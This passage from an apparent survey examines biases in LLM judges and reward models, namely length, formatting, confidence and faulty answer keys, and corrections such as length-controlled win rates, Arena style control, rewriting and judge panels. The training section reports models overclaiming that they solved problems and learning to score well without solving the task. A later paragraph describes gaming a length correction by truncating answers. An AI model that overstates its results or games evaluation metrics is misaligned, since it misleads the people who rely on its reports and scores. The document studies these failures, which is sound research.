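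The judge was much less sensitive to style. When Wang and colleagues made purely cosmetic edits to a proposal, it declared a tie in all 120 comparisons with the original. When they introduced an obvious defect into one part, it preferred the sound version every time. It also tended to prefer the sound version when the defect was subtle. Three human annotators compared a sample of the proposals, and their choices ranked the four models in the same order as the judge's did.

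These results suggest that a judge can largely ignore wording when it has something definite to look for. But the proposals all had the same format, and the stylistic differences made by the cosmetic edits may have been smaller than those between a short answer and a long, confident essay.

Philosophers could borrow the idea only in part. Someone who defines lying as saying what one believes to be false can state in advance that a counterexample would refute the definition. For example, an actor on stage says things he believes to be false, and most people wouldn't call that lying. But the raters in Drucker and Mahowald's study often disagreed about whether a counterexample succeeded. Scientists can name a measurement in a proposal that most researchers would accept as decisive, while testing a philosophical claim often requires another philosophical judgment.

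### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key removes the three biases, but the score can still be badly wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine answers to six physics benchmarks and sort the apparent mistakes into real errors by the model, correct answers that the grader had rejected, and faulty questions or reference solutions. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, only four of the 152 cases the physicists examined were real errors.

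In one problem, the tension in a rope is P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The reference solution is √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The automatic grader compared the two expressions symbol by symbol and gave the correct answer no credit.

After correcting the grading and repairing or dropping faulty questions, Ansari and colleagues tested the models again. These were GPT-5.6-Sol's average scores over several attempts:

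| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The scores before and after cover different sets of questions, so part of each increase may come from leaving questions out. On HLE-Physics, if the model had scored zero on the 86 questions later left out, their omission alone would have raised its score to about 82%. On PHYBench, the same calculation gives only about 30%, so most of the increase there must come from better grading.

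The corrected scores may also be slightly too high. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a faulty answer key.

Bad grading can also distort comparisons between models. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 26.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%. After the corrections, both scored about 90%. Perhaps Gemini 3.1 Pro more often wrote its answers in the form the grader expected. If so, the test had a style bias even though it was graded by correctness, because scores depended on the form of an expression.

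Mistakes like these add to the distortion that the three biases cause in a comparison with philosophy. In the example of the two models, suppose the answer key is wrong for a fifth of the science questions, so correct answers to them get no credit. A real gain of 15 points in science then appears as 12. The philosophy score still rises by 15, so the newer model seems to have improved more at philosophy, although its argument quality rose by only 5 points.

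Physicists can find and correct these mistakes because they can agree that two expressions are equal or that a question lacks a boundary condition. An inflated philosophy score is harder to check, because experts who reread the essays may share the original judge's tastes and have no agreed solution to compare their judgments with.

### How training can widen the difference

Developers also use graders' scores as rewards in training, so the scores shape the models. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the reward can be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. A longer or more confident solution earns nothing extra unless it leads to the right answer more often. For an essay, the reward usually comes from a reward model.

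In RM-Bench tests that paired a correct solution to a mathematics problem with a more elaborate wrong one, Skywork's reward model gave the wrong solution the higher reward about 72% of the time. Training on such preference rewards would push a model towards elaborate answers, whereas grading against an answer key would always favour the correct solution. Liu and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues (2023) among earlier warnings that preference training can favour style over substance, so that models do well on benchmarks without really solving the task.

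They also found some evidence that language models inherit biases from the reward models used to train them. They compared four language models, each trained with a different reward model. When the reward model was less affected by style on the chat items, the language model's scores in a later test depended less on length and formatting. With only four models, though, the relationship could easily be due to something else about the training data.

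Even a small difference in what the rewards favour can build up over repeated training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each round raises both science accuracy and the philosophy score by 3 points, but only 1 of the philosophy points comes from better arguments and the other 2 come from length and tone. After five rounds, both scores have risen by 15 points, but 10 of the 15 points in philosophy are inflation, as in the example of the two models.

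Checkable rewards usually depend on the right answer and not the reasoning behind it, which has its own side effects. Petrov and colleagues noticed that models often assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would hold in general, which can help in guessing a number but doesn't prove a theorem. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, while human contestants usually know when they haven't. On one problem, QwQ worked out that the answer was all even numbers, then gave its final answer as just 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that had taught models to put a single final answer in a box.

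These habits would be especially harmful in philosophy, where readers mostly want the reasoning. A model that guesses from a few cases might conclude that lying is always wrong because it's wrong in three examples. But the overall effect may not be negative, because training on mathematics could also make a model better at spotting invalid inferences in any subject. Cooper and colleagues doubted in 2025, however, that such training carried over well to conceptual questions.

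Preference training also makes the judge's scores less useful for evaluating the model. A high score from a judge is some evidence of good philosophy if the model never trained on that judge's scores, but after thousands of rounds of such training, it is partly evidence that the model learned to get high scores from that judge. A developer can reduce this problem by reserving a group of expert graders for testing, though this helps less if the experts prefer the same long, confident essays that the reward model scores highly.

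## Correcting scores statistically for length and style

If a judge gives longer answers extra credit, a researcher can estimate how much and subtract it. This requires only a record of past comparisons and the length of each answer, so the answers and the judge can stay the same. Deciding how much to subtract is difficult because longer answers sometimes deserve their higher scores.

### Length-controlled win rates

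Dubois and colleagues developed a length correction for AlpacaEval. Their length-controlled win rate estimates how often a system would beat the baseline system if both gave answers of the same length.

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 70% chance has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Dubois and colleagues start by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For a system m, the baseline b and a question x, the regression is:

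log-odds that m wins = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(L / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The first term is the difference in strength between the two systems. In the second term, L is the number of units by which m's answer is longer, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the weight on length implied by the judge's preferences. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. It is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two, and never exceeds 1. The third term allows for question difficulty, since a baseline that is good at coding is harder to beat on coding questions. γₓ is the difficulty of the question, and ψ measures how much difficulty affects each system.

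Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds for each question back into a probability, and average the probabilities. A system compared with itself still gets 50%, which wouldn't generally be true if they divided scores by length.

Suppose a system wins 70% of its comparisons on equally difficult philosophical questions, so its log-odds of winning are 0.85. If φ is 0.66 and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length contributes 0.66 × 0.76, or about 0.50. Subtracting this leaves 0.35, which gives a corrected win rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.35)), or about 59%. If length could plausibly contribute anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the corrected win rate could be anywhere from 51% to 66%.

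To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked systems to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are three systems' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers:

| System | Measure | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
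| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction almost eliminated the instructions' effect on Mixtral's scores, but it only reduced the range of Claude 2.1's scores from about 15 points to 12. The remaining difference could be length bias that the correction missed, or Claude 2.1's detailed answers could really have been better.

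The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 systems closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so chance could explain it. Human voters may also favour long answers, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge, so a ranking can agree closely with their votes and still contain a length bias.

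A developer can exploit the correction too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The only answers of normal length were therefore very good ones, so the regression predicted that the system would win far more often if all its answers were that long. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty for large length weights reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. A system that wrote full essays on easy philosophical questions and a single line on hard ones could gain an undeserved advantage in the same way.

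Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval, which has fairly simple English instructions. But at least two large leaderboards based on human votes now use a version of it by default.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

One of these leaderboards is Chatbot Arena itself, since renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors to the site ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site ranks systems with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single strength, β. The log-odds that voters prefer A to B are the difference between their strengths, β_A − β_B. The site chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two systems that voters have never compared directly if both have been compared with some of the same other systems.

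In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z values measure how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γ values are their weights. Li and colleagues divide each difference by the total for both answers, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. They rank the systems by β alone, which is equivalent to setting every style difference to zero.

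Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, and no other weight was above 0.031. At that weight, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of comparisons between equally strong systems. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

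The site has changed its methods several times since then. When Arena tested additional terms for emoji and positive tone in 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default since May 2025. But in August 2025 the site stopped using it by default on its leaderboard for models that search the web, because style had different effects there (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). In May 2026 it began correcting for two further biases in votes from ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models made by the same company as the model they had already been talking to.

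The other leaderboard is Compar:IA, which the French government runs. In July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first on its live ranking and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### Whether corrected rankings are more accurate

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested whether corrections like these bring a ranking closer to what models can do. They analysed about 127,000 Compar:IA votes on 116 models and adjusted for length, formatting, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure together. The adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, which used a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3 rose 43.

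The adjusted rankings didn't agree with other tests any better than the raw ranking did. For 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting alone lowered this to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.635. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with all six of the other benchmarks that had enough models to compare. Chance could explain these differences, but a correction that removed only bias should, if anything, have raised the correlations. One explanation is that better models also write longer and more clearly structured answers, so the correction removes some of the evidence that they are better. Another is that the benchmarks measured different qualities from the ones voters valued.

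In Huang and colleagues' study, style control removed one chatbot's fairly clear lead over another. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared these chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA's own chatbot, made from the same base. In a late round of voting, people preferred NVIDIA's answer to that of the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra in 39 of 65 comparisons, and preferred the other chatbot's answer in 18. The overall ratings also put NVIDIA's chatbot well ahead before style control, but about level with the other afterwards. If NVIDIA's longer or more formatted answers were more useful, the voters were right to prefer them and style control corrected too much.

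The estimated weights can also be unstable. Between the first and second stages of that study, the weight for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, while the weight for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. Longer answers often contain more bold text, so a regression can't easily separate the effects of the two on votes. With only about 800 votes in the first stage and 1,100 in the second, some of the change may also be chance.

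### Over-adjustment and unmeasured tone

In philosophy, the main danger is over-adjustment, or removing credit that an answer earned with its extra words. Cooper and colleagues include a critique of about 200 words that responds to a case for approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. One claim in favour of approval voting is that people can vote honestly without thinking strategically. The critique gives the example of Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Voting for both A and B would best express her views, but if she's confident that C will lose and worried that B will beat A, she should vote only for A.

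Four experts found no unnecessary material and almost no errors in this critique. They still gave it only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, largely because it attacks just one of several reasons for approval voting. The long Aunt Dahlia critique scored far higher with less than half as many words. A correction based on word count would deduct more from the voting critique, even though Alice's example is a large part of what makes its objection convincing.

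Suppose half of the 0.50 that length contributed in the earlier example came from arguments like this one. The evaluator should then subtract only 0.25, and the correct win rate is about 65%, not 59%. The evaluator can't tell from the votes alone which figure is correct, because the regression counts both padding and needed argument as length.

The correction can also leave bias in the score. If an assertive tone adds 0.20 to the system's log-odds and nobody has measured it, the 59% is still too high, and without the effect of tone it would be about 54%. If the system's longer answers also tend to be more assertive, the length term will absorb some of the effect of tone, so the evaluator will remove part of that bias by accident and overestimate the effect of length.

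Arena's experiment with emoji and positive tone suggests that this is a practical problem, because adjusting for them moved rankings that the site had already adjusted for length and formatting. But these features measure friendliness rather than confidence, and a friendly answer can be full of hedges. For philosophy, an evaluator would do better to count hedges, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did in scientific papers, and words such as "clearly". But a count can't separate hedges that are part of the claim from those that only affect its tone.

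### When one system always writes more

A regression estimates the effect of length by comparing cases where the difference in length varies. If one system's essays are always 300 words longer than the other's, there is no such variation. These three explanations of a 70% win rate then fit the comparisons equally well:

| Log-odds from strength | Log-odds from length | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
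| 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 59% |
| −0.15 | 1.00 | 46% |

The wordier system could be clearly better or slightly worse. Dubois and colleagues penalise large length weights to prevent cheating. That penalty would favour an answer near the top of the table, but nothing in the comparisons supports that answer.

Arena largely avoids the problem by estimating one length weight from votes on many systems. This assumes that extra length has the same effect whichever system wrote the answer and however long the answer already is. Zilinskas and colleagues' results cast doubt on the second assumption. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. A weight estimated from short chatbot replies could therefore be far too large for philosophical essays.

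Using many systems also makes it important to account for which system wrote each answer. When Zilinskas and colleagues ignored this, an extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 11.0% when they included a separate strength term for each model, so much of the apparent effect of bold text came from differences between the models that used it and those that didn't.

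### Matching answers by length

An evaluator can compare only answers of similar length instead of estimating a length weight. Hu and colleagues do this with AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with baseline answers of several lengths for each question. The judge compares the tested system's answer with a baseline answer from the same length range.

Hu and colleagues tried this on the question about the offensive tweet, where GPT-4 and the human voters had disagreed. The two agreed when both answers were around 600 words. Hu and colleagues also used the method to study preference training in the TÜLU 2 family of models. Training raised the models' win rates on both AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca, but by less on AdapAlpaca, which suggests that some of the gain on AlpacaEval came from longer answers.

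Matching needs no formula for the effect of length, and the judge compares two real answers. However, a baseline that normally answers a simple question in 200 words may have to pad its answer to reach 600, which favours a system that normally writes at that length. Matching also doesn't control what the answers contain. One 800-word essay on free will might develop a single objection while another lists eight, and a judge with the informativeness bias that Zou and colleagues measured could favour the list.

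A simpler method sorts the comparisons into those where the system wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, then averages the two win rates to get a balanced win rate. This works badly when one group is small. Suppose a system writes more on 95 of 100 questions and wins 68 of those and two of the other five. Its raw win rate is 70%, but its balanced win rate is the average of 71.6% and 40%, or about 56%. One more win among those five questions would raise the balanced win rate to about 66%. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, this method agreed slightly less well with human votes than the length-controlled win rate and was much easier to exploit by cutting answers short.

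### What an evaluator of philosophical essays would need

An evaluator would need each system to answer the same questions at several lengths, so that length varies within each system's work. The most important addition would be a measure of argument quality that doesn't come from the judge under study. Experts could rate a sample of the essays, and the evaluator could add their ratings to the regression:

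log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + a × (difference in length) + q × (difference in expert rating)

Here, *a* is the effect of length between essays that experts consider equally good, and *q* is the effect of the quality they recognise. The evaluator would then subtract only the length term. If adding the expert ratings reduced length's contribution from 0.50 to 0.20, the corrected win rate in the example would be 66% instead of 59%.

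Errors in the expert ratings limit this method. If the ratings are noisy, length will still predict some of the quality they missed, and the correction will remove too much. Averaging several experts' ratings would reduce this problem. But if the experts share the judge's preference for long essays, their ratings will contain the same bias, and the correction will remove too little. A rubric like Cooper and colleagues', which gives no credit for wordiness alone, should help with that.

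Cooper and colleagues' dataset would be a reasonable place to start, since it has expert ratings and critiques of very different lengths. Its main weakness for this purpose is that only 279 of the 442 positions in the 2025 version have two or more rated critiques, and relatively few of those have a good mix of strong and weak critiques. The experts' own long critiques are almost always strong, so the evaluator would also need more long critiques that are bad and short ones that are good.

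Estimating the length weight precisely also takes many comparisons. With 795 votes, Huang and colleagues could estimate it only to within about 0.2 either way. Halving that uncertainty would take about 3,200 votes, roughly four times as many. At twenty minutes per comparison, philosophers would need more than a thousand hours. An LLM judge could make that many comparisons quickly, leaving the experts to rate a smaller sample.

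The corrections described here were developed on general questions, so applying their weights to philosophy is an extrapolation. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated the effect of bold text separately for 14 subjects, none of them philosophy. The estimates ranged from 15% higher odds of winning in education to 64% in politics and government, although those for smaller subjects were imprecise. *Search Arena* (2025) also estimated the effect of length separately for different kinds of question. *SciArena* (2025) is a closer comparison to philosophy because it uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank systems on open-ended questions, in this case about scientific literature. It discusses length and formatting as possible sources of bias. Its questions have no simple answer key, but readers can still check the answers against the literature.

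Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together and stating what the adjustment removes. For the system in the example, a philosophy benchmark would list both 70% and 59%, with a note that the lower figure is based on the assumption that extra length deserves no credit. The right figure could still be below 59%, since an unmeasured preference for assertive answers may also have raised the score.

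## Changing the text or the judge's instructions

An evaluator can change the answers before anyone judges them, or change how the judge works, instead of correcting scores afterwards. The simplest change is a word limit, which is free to impose. If every system has to answer in about 300 words, length can hardly affect the score. The systems need to know the limit in advance, because cutting finished answers at 300 words would remove conclusions, and judges rightly mark down an argument that stops halfway.

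A length limit doesn't correct for polish or tone. A judge can also still prefer five undeveloped objections to one developed objection, since GPT-4o still favoured more informative answers after Zou and colleagues made the answers nearly equal in length.

A length limit also weakens some arguments more than others. Most of the point of the long Aunt Dahlia critique fits into 22 words: "The argument needs a premise that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. That premise is moral." The critique of approval voting would lose more, because Alice's example takes many words to set up. An evaluator could ask a philosopher to draft a good answer to each question and set the limit a little above the length of that answer.

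### Rewriting every answer in one style

A language model can rewrite all the answers in the same style before the judge sees them. This targets fluency and confidence biases, and length bias if the rewriter aims for a fixed length. It takes one extra model call per answer. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives an example of suitable instructions, which required GPT-4o to polish each answer by changing only word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, and to leave every claim and argument alone. GPT-4o polished both answers in each pair so that neither would gain an advantage.

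Rewriting a text may not make a judge's scores much more accurate. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 mathematics answers by students that an LLM judge had misscored by at least two points, and rewrote them in a standard format. The judge still misscored 64 of them by at least that much, so it evidently struggled mainly with the students' reasoning rather than the presentation. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, rewording philosophical critiques also made little difference to the judge.

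A rewriter can also add its own bias. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across these paraphrases and rewrites of the findings as news, three models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often. An LLM judge made these comparisons. It matched average human opinion better than a typical person did, but people often disagreed about which text sounded more certain.

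When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty, the average share of altered paraphrases fell only from about 51% to 40%.

### Losing a qualification that carries the argument

The long Aunt Dahlia critique shows how much a small change can matter. The critic treats the premise that all her beliefs are true as a moral claim "if we interpret 'ought' in the way needed for the argument to go through". The condition is important because the argument's author has already said that this premise is purely descriptive. The critic answers that the conclusion about Bertie follows only if the premise covers what people really ought to do.

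A rewriter asked for direct prose might produce, "The premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true is a moral claim." This version is shorter and sounds more confident, but it omits the critic's reason, so the critic now merely contradicts the author.

A rewriter asked for an even shorter version might write, "One of the premises already contains an 'ought'." That sentence summarises the short, mistaken critique equally well. The experts rated the two critiques at opposite ends of the scale, but a judge who saw only this summary of each would have to give them the same score.

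To catch such losses, experts could rate a sample of answers before and after rewriting, without knowing which version they were reading. At ten minutes per rating, checking both versions of 100 answers would take about 33 hours.

### Reducing essays to premises and conclusions

An evaluator can go further and replace each essay with a numbered list of premises and a conclusion. This removes most of the padding, polish and tone. The long Aunt Dahlia critique survives it well:

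1. The argument works only if one of its premises says that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do.
2. A premise that says this is a moral premise.
3. So the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is" alone.

The qualification is now a premise in its own right, so a judge can't easily overlook it.

Scoring premises separately may also make judges more accurate. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on criticisms from peer reviews of machine-learning papers. Graduate students and language models assessed each criticism both as a whole and premise by premise. GPT-5's agreement with the students, measured by F1, was 0.22 for whole criticisms and 0.48 when a criticism counted as faulty if any of its premises was false.

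But the students' verdicts changed with the method too. If more criticisms counted as faulty under the premise rule, F1 would tend to rise even without better judgment. The study also didn't measure length, fluency or confidence bias.

Extracting the premises is itself difficult. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, tested six model set-ups with ordinary prompting and found that the conclusion followed from the extracted premises only 39% to 81% of the time. Some lists omitted an essential premise, included rhetoric as a premise, or turned a claim about one medicine into a claim about all medicines. Their own system checks each list with a logic program and revises it until the conclusion follows, except where the original argument is invalid.

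A list that passes this check may still obscure the hard question. The system can make a non-deductive argument valid by adding the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. The judge then has to decide whether that added premise is true, which may be what the philosophers disagree about.

An extractor can also improve an essay by accident. In this dataset of general arguments, the original text left about 41% of the premises unstated. An extractor could fill such gaps, as a charitable reader does, and the essay would get credit for premises the extractor added. If the extractor marked each premise as stated or supplied, the judge could allow for this.

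### Testing a judge with altered pairs

The evaluator can also measure how biased the judge is by testing it on two versions of an answer that differ only in length, polish or tone. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* tests length by expanding the worse answer in each pair by about 50%, using redundant phrases, elaboration and examples that restate existing points. If a judge chose correctly before the expansion and incorrectly after it, the extra words probably caused the error. In philosophy, an extra example may strengthen an argument, so it would be safer to add only repetition and empty phrases.

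Tone is easier to vary by hand. An evaluator can insert "clearly" or "it seems" and state the same probability in both versions, as in the example of the two drivers. It is harder to make pairs that differ only in polish. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses a set of GPT-4 rewrites that add headings and emoji, and notes that the rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answer.

### Why RATE rewrites a text twice

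Rewriters tend to make the same unrequested changes every time, and Reber and colleagues' RATE method uses this to cancel those changes out. Their rewriter, GPT-4o, nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature it was asked to change. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model gave one of these reviews a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6.

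Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. RATE instead has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it begins with a vowel again, then compares the two rewrites. The second rewrite, which still had no typing errors, also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, which is presumably correct.

The same reasoning applies to length. Suppose a reward model would give a long essay L points and a short version S points, and that any rewriting adds e points by tidying the prose:

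original long essay − short rewrite = L − (S + e) = L − S − e

long rewrite of the short rewrite − short rewrite = (L + e) − (S + e) = L − S

Comparing the original with its rewrite gets the effect of length wrong by e, while comparing the two rewrites gets it right.

In the vowel test, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typing errors Reber and colleagues added, while the estimate from a single rewrite drifted away from zero. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. When they applied RATE to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. They suggest that the apparent length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, though none of the texts they used were philosophical.

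RATE assumes that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the reward whether the text is long or short. The first assumption could easily fail for philosophical essays. If a model drops qualifications when it shortens an essay and adds new examples when it lengthens one, rewriting twice won't cancel those changes.

Belem and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48% of scientific findings when paraphrasing them and 75% when rewriting them as news, so the distortion depends on the task. When it repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. A second rewrite may therefore sound more certain than the first, and RATE's estimate would include the difference.

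### Warnings, separate scores and reference answers

An evaluator can add a one-line warning about length to the judge's instructions. *Rent-a-RAG* (2026), for example, includes "Do not favour brevity or verbosity" in its judge prompt but doesn't measure the effect. When Belem and colleagues told their rewriters to preserve certainty, increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but many paraphrases still changed the level of certainty. A warning about length might likewise correct the judge's average bias but leave it too harsh on some long essays and too generous to others. An evaluator can check this by running the judge on padded pairs with and without the warning.

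Scoring each criterion separately is meant to stop polish from influencing the whole judgment. Cooper and colleagues' seven-part rubric scores philosophical critiques this way, though they didn't compare it with a single overall score. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges applied more consistent standards across different pairs of answers when they first wrote down a rubric for the question. But a judge can apply a bad rubric consistently, and if "completeness" is one of the criteria, separate scores may even reward length.

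Reference answers give the judge something besides the prose to base its verdict on. Philosophers can rarely supply a correct answer, but can often supply the best known reply to an objection. *ReviewScore* tried something similar by showing Claude Sonnet 4 the paper authors' responses to their reviewers. The model's F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.49 on criticisms that gave reasons. On claims without reasons, F1 fell from 0.22 to 0.13, although another measure of agreement improved slightly.

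The results suggest that a known reply helps a judge assess an argument. But authors defend their own papers, so a judge that reads only a utilitarian's reply may become too harsh on critics of utilitarianism. Lee and colleagues also found, using hedged answers, that reference answers don't remove confidence bias.

### Reasons before verdicts: *Judging the Judges*

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared several controls on the same five judges. It measured preference for length with 50 pairs of answers to general questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, a short one and an expanded version meant to add no new facts. A judge's preference for length was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

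On 25 other pairs, the judges nearly always preferred a full answer to the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so even those that favoured padding could usually recognise a complete answer.

Soumik also measured how often the judges agreed with human choices on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark of general questions. The controls were:

- judging each pair in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differed
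- giving separate scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning
- giving reasons before the verdict
- combining all three

These are the results for reasons first and for the combination:

| Judge | Length preference: plain prompt | Reasons first | Combined | Agreement with people: plain prompt | Reasons first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
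| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |

Of the 20 combinations of five judges and four controls, only two showed a significant improvement in agreement in a test that compared verdicts pair by pair and corrected for multiple tests. Both used the combined control, one with Claude Sonnet 4 and the other with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A regression on the same data found a third significant improvement, for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasons first. Separate scores alone produced no significant gain for any judge.

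The combined control made four of the five judges more favourable to longer text, including the two whose agreement with people improved most clearly. This may be because the people also preferred longer answers. If so, choosing a judge of philosophy by its agreement with ordinary users could mean choosing one with a larger length bias.

The length figures are rough. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a surplus of only six pairs, which may be due to chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was the shorter of the two.

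Formatting had a larger effect than length on most judges. When the same content appeared as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type, the preference for the formatted version was between +0.40 and +0.76 for four judges and +0.10 for GPT-4o. When the judges gave reasons first, this preference fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time, but this is weak evidence of what readers want because one of them was Soumik.

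Reasons also helped on 200 harder pairs in which the worse answer had some superficial appeal. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 74% to 87%. Judging in both orders lowered the accuracy of all five judges on these pairs, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties. The combined control cost about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4.

None of these questions were philosophical. Cooper and colleagues tested models on philosophical critiques in 2025 and found that extra reasoning made little difference, but that adding a few worked examples to the prompt could make a model reason more thoroughly and avoid some of its mistakes. Experts need time to prepare the examples, but the evaluator can reuse them for every answer.

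### Several judges from different developers

A panel of judges can cancel biases that differ between models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model was the biggest source of disagreement between judges, which is a reason to vary the model as well as the prompt. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families each favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families.

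Familiar wording may be part of the reason. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for the probability each judge assigned to the text, their estimate of the preference shrank by 61%, though they don't treat this as proof of a cause. If the explanation is right, a mixed panel should reduce the kind of fluency bias that favours predictable text.

Panels can't remove a bias that their members share. In Soumik's figures, a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3-70B has an average preference of 0.24 for longer text, because Claude's slight preference for shorter text offsets some of the others' bias. The same panel's average preference for formatted text is 0.61, even though its members come from three developers.

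According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), earlier research found that a mixed panel of smaller models outperformed a single leading model as a judge, at as little as a seventh of the cost. Choosing which models to combine is harder. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that having a model from the same family check a judge wasn't enough, and that the best checker from another family depended on which bias was involved.

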